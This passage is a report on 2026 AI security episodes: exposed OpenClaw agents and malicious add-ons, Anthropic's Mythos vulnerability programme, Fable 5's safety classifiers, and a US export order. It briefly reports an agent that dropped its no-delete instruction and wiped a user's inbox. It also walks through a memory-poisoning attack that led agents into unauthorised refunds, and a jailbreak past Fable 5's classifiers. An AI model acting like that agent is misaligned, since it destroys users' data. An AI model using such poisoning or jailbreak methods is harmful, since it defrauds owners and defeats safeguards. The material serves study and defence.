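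| Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Later the same day | Read the total from the live dashboard |

The first count missed panels that already had the OpenClaw name. The second included installations that had gone offline by the end of the period but missed any on an unusual port. The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so the second and third counts may roughly agree.

Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, interpreted the jump to 135,000 exposed installations as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase probably was growth, but a search that has just begun also keeps finding installations that already existed. The dashboard's total later passed 220,000, according to Penligent, a security vendor. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) gives that figure as the number of installations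 in use, although the article it cites was about exposed ones.

By 31 March, a count based on Censys scans stood at about 63,000. That is less than half of 135,000 but nearly three times Censys's January figure, so whether the number rose or fell depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison.

Censys found that most exposed panels still required a token, so exposure did not necessarily mean open access. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% as vulnerable to remote takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* put the vulnerable share at 63%. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

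Counts of malicious add-ons vary widely. Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and on 1 February reported 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February, the market had grown to over 10,700 add-ons and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to 8%. Antiy counted 1,184 up to 5 February, but included add-ons that ClawHub had since removed. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of these. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, identified only 49 of 2,556 add-ons as likely to be malicious, perhaps because it used a different standard or examined the market at a different time.

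None of these figures is a count of victims. Sixty malicious add-ons still online in early February had a total of 14,285 downloads, but some of those may have come from researchers or from attackers trying to make the add-ons look popular. MITRE classed attacks through add-ons as "realized", meaning they had happened in the wild, and most of the other methods only as "demonstrated". Ying and colleagues describe a widely reported loss that involved no attacker. An agent shortened its record of a long task, dropped the instruction not to delete anything, and then deleted a user's entire inbox.

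### Poisoning an agent's memory

Better defaults would not have made OpenClaw safe. Wang and colleagues installed it on a Mac Mini, connected it to Gmail and to a payment account in test mode, and tried to make it do 12 harmful things. These included emailing a scan of the owner's passport to a stranger and refunding all recent customers. The attacks altered material that the agent carries from one session to the next: its memory, its rules and owner profile, or its add-ons. One worked like this:

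1. The attacker gets the agent to note in its memory that the owner regularly issues a batch of refunds.
2. In a later session, a message asks for the usual refunds.
3. The agent finds the false habit in its memory and pays out without asking. Without that note, it would have asked for confirmation.

The team ran 88 test cases five times on each of four AI models and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking first.

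| What the attacker altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Rules or owner profile | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Add-ons | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Opus 4.6 resisted attacks best overall, but its caution did not stop every attack through add-ons. Only 3.3% of these attacks worked when the malicious instructions were in text that the model read, but all of them worked when the instructions were in a script that the agent ran without reading.

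The team then tested defences. A checklist that Sonnet 4.5 had to complete before acting cut the success rate of false memories to 17.5%, but malicious add-ons still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Telling the agents to protect their memory and profile files reduced the share of harmful changes they accepted from 87% to 5%. That instruction also blocked nearly all harmless changes, so the agents could hardly learn anything about their owners.

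The test system sent its messages through Telegram, the owner's own channel, and the add-on tests assumed that the owner had already installed the add-on. The percentages therefore describe what happens after an attacker has reached the agent, and a stranger who can only email it would probably succeed less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the design and not in any one model. Their conclusion is convincing for memory, because nobody can reliably tell a false note from a true one. For scripts, though, they recommend code signing and isolation, two ordinary precautions that ClawHub had left out.

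### Repairs, February to October 2026

The project fixed reported flaws quickly. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* lists five official vulnerabilities, all patched between 20 and 30 January. But users had to install the updates, and 78% of the panels in the 9 February count still had one of the two older names, so most of them probably lacked the patches. Techzine reported that Belgium's national cybersecurity centre had warned about the flaws.

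ClawHub's moderators removed malicious add-ons by hand. Steinberger added a button for reporting them, and the market automatically hid any add-on that three users had reported. ClawHub then began to scan add-ons with VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, and with its own tool, ClawScan. In June it added a scanner from Nvidia.

Scanning stopped the crudest attacks but missed others. In April Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) described an add-on that had passed the official checks despite containing a hidden remote-control program. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious add-ons that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One got past the scanners because 22 megabytes of padding made the file too large for them to examine. Another used the same fake installation step as the February campaign and still received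 a "Pass". A third gave financial advice that steered users to links that earned its publisher commission, behavior an antivirus program would have little reason to flag. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

The project was still active in the autumn. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported changes to installation, add-ons and security in September. By OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the manual had pages on storing secrets and whom the agent should trust. These changes suggest the project was maturing, but they don't show how many users run a safe setup.

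### The case for releasing it

The code and the market were public, so outsiders could examine both, and they found the main faults within days of the surge in users. Microsoft had taken four to five months to repair EchoLeak in Copilot. Outsiders could also check the alarming claims, and the review of the code found that none of five further flaws listed on SecurityScorecard's dashboard was exploitable in the current version. However, attackers could read the same code, and Microsoft's repair, though slower, reached every customer at once.

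OpenClaw also gave users an assistant that was always on, worked across their chat apps and could operate the whole computer, which no large company then offered. Large companies had good reason to hesitate, since they would have been held responsible for its mistakes. Steinberger gave the program away and was frank about its faults, and many early users were engineers who could judge the risk.

That defence is weaker for people who never chose to use OpenClaw. Cruz found installations on the networks of healthcare, financial and government organisations, whose patients and customers had no say. The defence also doesn't excuse the add-on market, where reviewing add-ons before publication would have delayed new ones only briefly and would probably have caught hundreds of near-identical fakes.

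Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project, and it became popular before anyone had organised the work of securing it. These origins do not fit Anderson's explanation for insecure products, in which a company races to dominate its market.

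## Claude Mythos: giving defenders access first, 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. These defenders had a definite task, unlike most potential victims of GPT-2, who could do little to prepare when OpenAI held that model back. Outsiders can also partly measure how much of the repair work the defenders completed.

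### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three examples of what the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a carefully reviewed operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

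Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to develop exploits. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. They gave this as a main reason for the restricted release.

Anthropic also expected competitors to catch up soon. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months and warned that some developers might release similarly capable models without safeguards. Anthropic admitted that its own safeguards were not yet strong enough.

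### Who got access

The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

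On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if one supplier's repairs protect all its customers, but it does little for an organisation that depends on software it wrote itself. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (the people who look after open-source programs) would probably need such tools, while about 200 organisations had them.

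*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that developers of open-source software and industrial control systems might lack both access to Mythos and the money for repairs.

### How good was Mythos at hacking?

The best early outside evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute first set exercises in which a model had to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could do before April 2025. A harder test simulated an attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a person's work. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance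 rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access to them.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

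Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly catalogued serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the partners had also begun to spend far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos found a single minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its clearer advantage was raising fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit.

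### From suspected flaw to patch

Besides the partners' work on their own products, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. A flaw passes through five steps:

1. The model reports a suspected flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. The maintainer receives the report in private. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which skip step 2.
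4. The maintainer writes and releases a patch.
5. Users install the patch. Anthropic's figures do not cover this step.

The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) gives all the figures for May, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives those for November.

| What the number counts | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
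| Candidates that outside firms had checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Checked candidates that were real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Flaws reported directly, without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported flaws | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that a maintainer had answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

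By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Outsiders, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Maintainers fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. Dividing by all 23,019 candidate flaws would give 0.4%, but maintainers hadn't been told about most of those. Even 6% is too pessimistic, because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. For serious flaws alone, the share was 14%, or 75 of 530.

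The 90.6% comes from candidates that the model had rated as serious, so it may not apply to the rest. It also doesn't apply to the 1,596 reported flaws, most of which had not gone through the outside check. Anthropic predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws by applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates, which assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. None of these figures include the more than 10,000 serious flaws that the partners had found by May.

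By November the patched share had doubled to 12%, but maintainers had answered only 71% of reports, down from 91%. The backlog had also grown, because Anthropic's models had added almost 15,000 candidates since May, while the number of reported flaws had risen by about 3,500.

In May, Anthropic explained that many reports were still within the 90 days its policy normally allows for a fix. By November, that period had passed for the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in those reports, about 60% would still have had no known patch, though some may have been duplicates.

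### VulnCheck's audits

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's figures against the ledger, a public list of the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) identified ten entries that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. By September, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

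The latest audit, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated that number as the whole project's total, which is too low because the dashboard listed 629. Part of the difference may arise because the ledger doesn't reveal which flaw an entry covers until the disclosure period ends. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, adds that neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

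VulnCheck also asked how 94.2% of the findings could be valid when Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) answers most of that question. A finding counts as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The 94.2% is therefore a poor measure of how useful a report is to the person who receives it. VulnCheck put the duplicates at 4.4% of all candidates, but Anthropic records them in the ledger, where they make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries.

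### Why repairs fell behind

Once a flaw is found, patching it takes more work than one might expect. The maintainer has to understand the cause, change the code without breaking anything else, test it on different systems and warn users. For many open-source programs, a few volunteers do all this in their spare time. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

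Poor reports from other people's AI tools had already worn out some maintainers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), curl closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and FFmpeg's maintainers complained of "CVE slop" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of flaws). Reviewers can easily miss a good report among so many poor ones.

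Even excellent vulnerability reports create work for maintainers. The programmer who maintains radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, asked Anthropic to scan it in October, and received 372 reports two weeks later. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes them as well written, with steps to reproduce each problem and no false alarms. But radare2 is one person's hobby, with over a million lines of code, and its policy is to publish and fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

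Organisations that can assign paid staff do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser and shipped the repairs in a single version on 21 April. According to the same radare2 maintainer, the work took more than 100 developers about two months. Anthropic also reported that businesses using its Claude Security tool, which uses a weaker public model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

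Delays in releasing fixes are also becoming more dangerous. Attackers learn about flaws from patches, and anyone can see an open-source patch as soon as it is added to the code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now use these patches to create working exploits, so projects need to release fixes faster.

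Anthropic tried to help maintainers fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. In October it introduced a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). These fixes save time, but maintainers still have to check them. VulnCheck objects that maintainers must also check whether the reports are right, and notes that curl declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

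### The US clearinghouse

In July the US government announced a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, called Gold Eagle. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June, and the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". It is supposed to work as follows:

1. AI developers, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure submit flaws voluntarily.
2. Gold Eagle merges duplicate reports and checks that the flaws are real. It also coordinates scanning so that several organisations don't search the same code.
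3. Government and industry engineers decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. The software's maker receives the details through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose software institute helped to found CERT in 1988.

Like CERT, Gold Eagle can't make anyone write or install a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how it would protect the data, which would be valuable to attackers. The programme also relied on a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 September, that shields companies from liability when they share such information. An official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

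Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities. That help could matter because, if maintainers can fix only a fraction of the flaws, they need to choose the right ones, and Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide. But a volunteer with 372 valid reports mainly needs more people to help fix the flaws.

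### Objections and Anthropic's answers

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details at first. According to its technical post, over 99% of the flaws had no patch when the project launched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding so that anyone can later confirm that the released details match. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records. Schneier's complaint has weakened since June because Anthropic has now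 published details of many flaws, although the mismatched totals still make the record hard to check.

Epoch AI's review supports Schneier's doubts about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. But Mythos was clearly better at exploiting them, so Anthropic's main reason for caution still holds. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for restricting Mythos fails if older models can do largely the same. That is right, but only if they can also exploit flaws about as well.

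A company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. People accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since partners who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos. Anthropic answers that it wanted to release such models widely once it had safeguards. The commercial motive is a reason to rely on outside tests, and the AI Security Institute's results support at least part of Anthropic's warning.

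The objection that small defenders were excluded is harder to answer. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, welcomed free access for maintainers but warned against concentrating such tools among those with "the cash and the headcount" (Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*). Anthropic replied that it was starting with widely used software and would expand. It could not admit everyone, because a larger group would make leaks and misuse of the model more likely. Still, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy.

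### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and offered vetted defenders a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested the security version was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos used an older version of Mythos or tests too easy to separate the two. Palo Alto Networks used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and found 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month.

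OpenAI reached at least one small project before Anthropic did. radare2's maintainer had early access to OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, and had fixed every bug it found months before Anthropic's scanner arrived. Using Mythos, the scanner then found hundreds more, but it also builds, runs and tests the program, so the result isn't due to the model alone.

Anthropic has since moved towards having security professionals apply for access. On 6 October it opened three levels of access for those who qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

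### Was the head start used?

Anthropic's lead over other AI companies was short, since OpenAI had a comparable tool within about five weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards. The length of defenders' lead over attackers is harder to determine and depends partly on how soon freely downloadable models catch up.

Large software makers used the time to patch their products. Besides Mozilla's repairs, Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Microsoft said its monthly patch count would keep growing. Nobody has published how many of their 10,000 serious flaws the partners fixed.

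Open-source projects used much less of it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many they would have exploited without Glasswing. Users may also be slow to install the patches, as they were with Code Red.

Anthropic could have foreseen the shortage of people to fix flaws. On the day of the launch, Zemlin wrote that open-source maintainers had "never faced more stress". Yet Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much for free use of its model as it donated to open-source groups. It also didn't release its free scanner, which proposes fixes, until October, six months after the first partners began searching.

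## The US export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public while Glasswing's partners were still working through the flaws Mythos had found. Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 with an export order, and nobody could use it for 18 days. By contrast, the government never managed in the 1990s to take an encryption program away from people who already had it.

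| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that invites AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick orders Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
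| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can hack, to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to prepare a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licences for new models.

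Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different law. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) pointed out that officials had almost certainly not finished the classified test by then.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had to keep both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans too and left its other models online.

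### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The main difference is that Fable 5 runs behind a full set of safety classifiers, while Anthropic lifted some of these for Mythos 5. A request to Fable 5 goes through three steps:

1. The classifiers check the request, and the model's output, for signs of hacking or of dangerous biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.
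2. If they find nothing, Fable 5 answers.
3. If they find something, they stop Fable 5 from answering. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request, and the user gets a notice.

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so a classifier can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent, and it means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches tasks that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

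A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, as a made-up example shows. Suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. One setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it misses 5 harmful requests and blocks about 500 harmless ones. A stricter setting catches 99% but wrongly blocks 4%, so it misses only 1 harmful request but blocks about 4,000 harmless ones.

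At launch, the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's count. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help.

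### What Amazon reported

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had reached only into the safety margin.

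These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a method that produced routine results for Amazon might have produced more dangerous ones for someone else. Outsiders can hardly judge, since only one outside expert is known to have read the report, according to LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026). That expert thought the government had overreacted.

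Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer with an everyday bug may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic did not say how much more often this happens, and the 5% figure dates from before the change.

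### The government's reasons

Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear had some basis. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it believed was Chinese, had used the company's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

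*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In his account, a company that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the problem grave and said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". If officials believed that, they had reason not to spend months writing a public rule.

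Anthropic had also spent two months warning people about Mythos. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm (S&P Global (2026)).

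A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. That doesn't necessarily contradict Sacks, since officials may have changed their minds when they saw Amazon's report.

### Objections from Anthropic and security experts

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak is a poor reason to recall a product, because every AI company's safeguards are vulnerable to them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s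 Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. One strong objection is that Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks over a fault that had little to do with them. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the partners were using Mythos 5 without most of those safeguards, with the government's knowledge. Cutting off their access made sense only if officials were worried about foreigners using Mythos 5 at all.

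The shutdown also had little visible benefit. Anthropic used the time to build a better classifier, but it could probably have done this with the model online, because it runs Fable 5 on computers it can update at any time.

Some people suspected the export order was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). But that ruling concerned a separate dispute and does not establish why the Commerce Department issued the order.

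Some evidence also goes against the revenge theory. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, though this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. That explains why it covered only foreigners, the only people export law can restrict, even though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

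### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one so broadly before.

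Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The second power fits badly with an order that also covered Britons and Canadians.

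A harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of the technology. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions, but never the model's parameters or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

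The department's best reply may be that access gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

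Another argument Rozenshtein suggests is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build hacking tools. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who had direct access to the models' parameters. Rozenshtein notes that excluding them might have removed some of the people needed to fix the problem.

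Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code also ended without a final ruling because the government loosened its rules. Because no court ruled on the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department can try its legal argument again on another AI company.

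### How far the comparison with PGP holds

Critics of the order often mention PGP, Philip Zimmermann's encryption program. Girnus, for example, noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed. But PGP differs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in ways that affect how likely this order is to fail.

| | PGP | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What users got | A complete copy of the program | Answers from a model on company servers |
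| Could its maker withdraw it? | No, and copies soon appeared abroad | Yes, within hours |
| Whom the controls stopped | Few people who wanted it | Every user, including Americans |
| What the government did | Investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case | Ended the order after 18 days |
| Use in an attack | Could hide an attacker's messages | Could help carry out the attack |
| Alternatives | Other encryption programs, many of them foreign | Weaker models, some of them Chinese |

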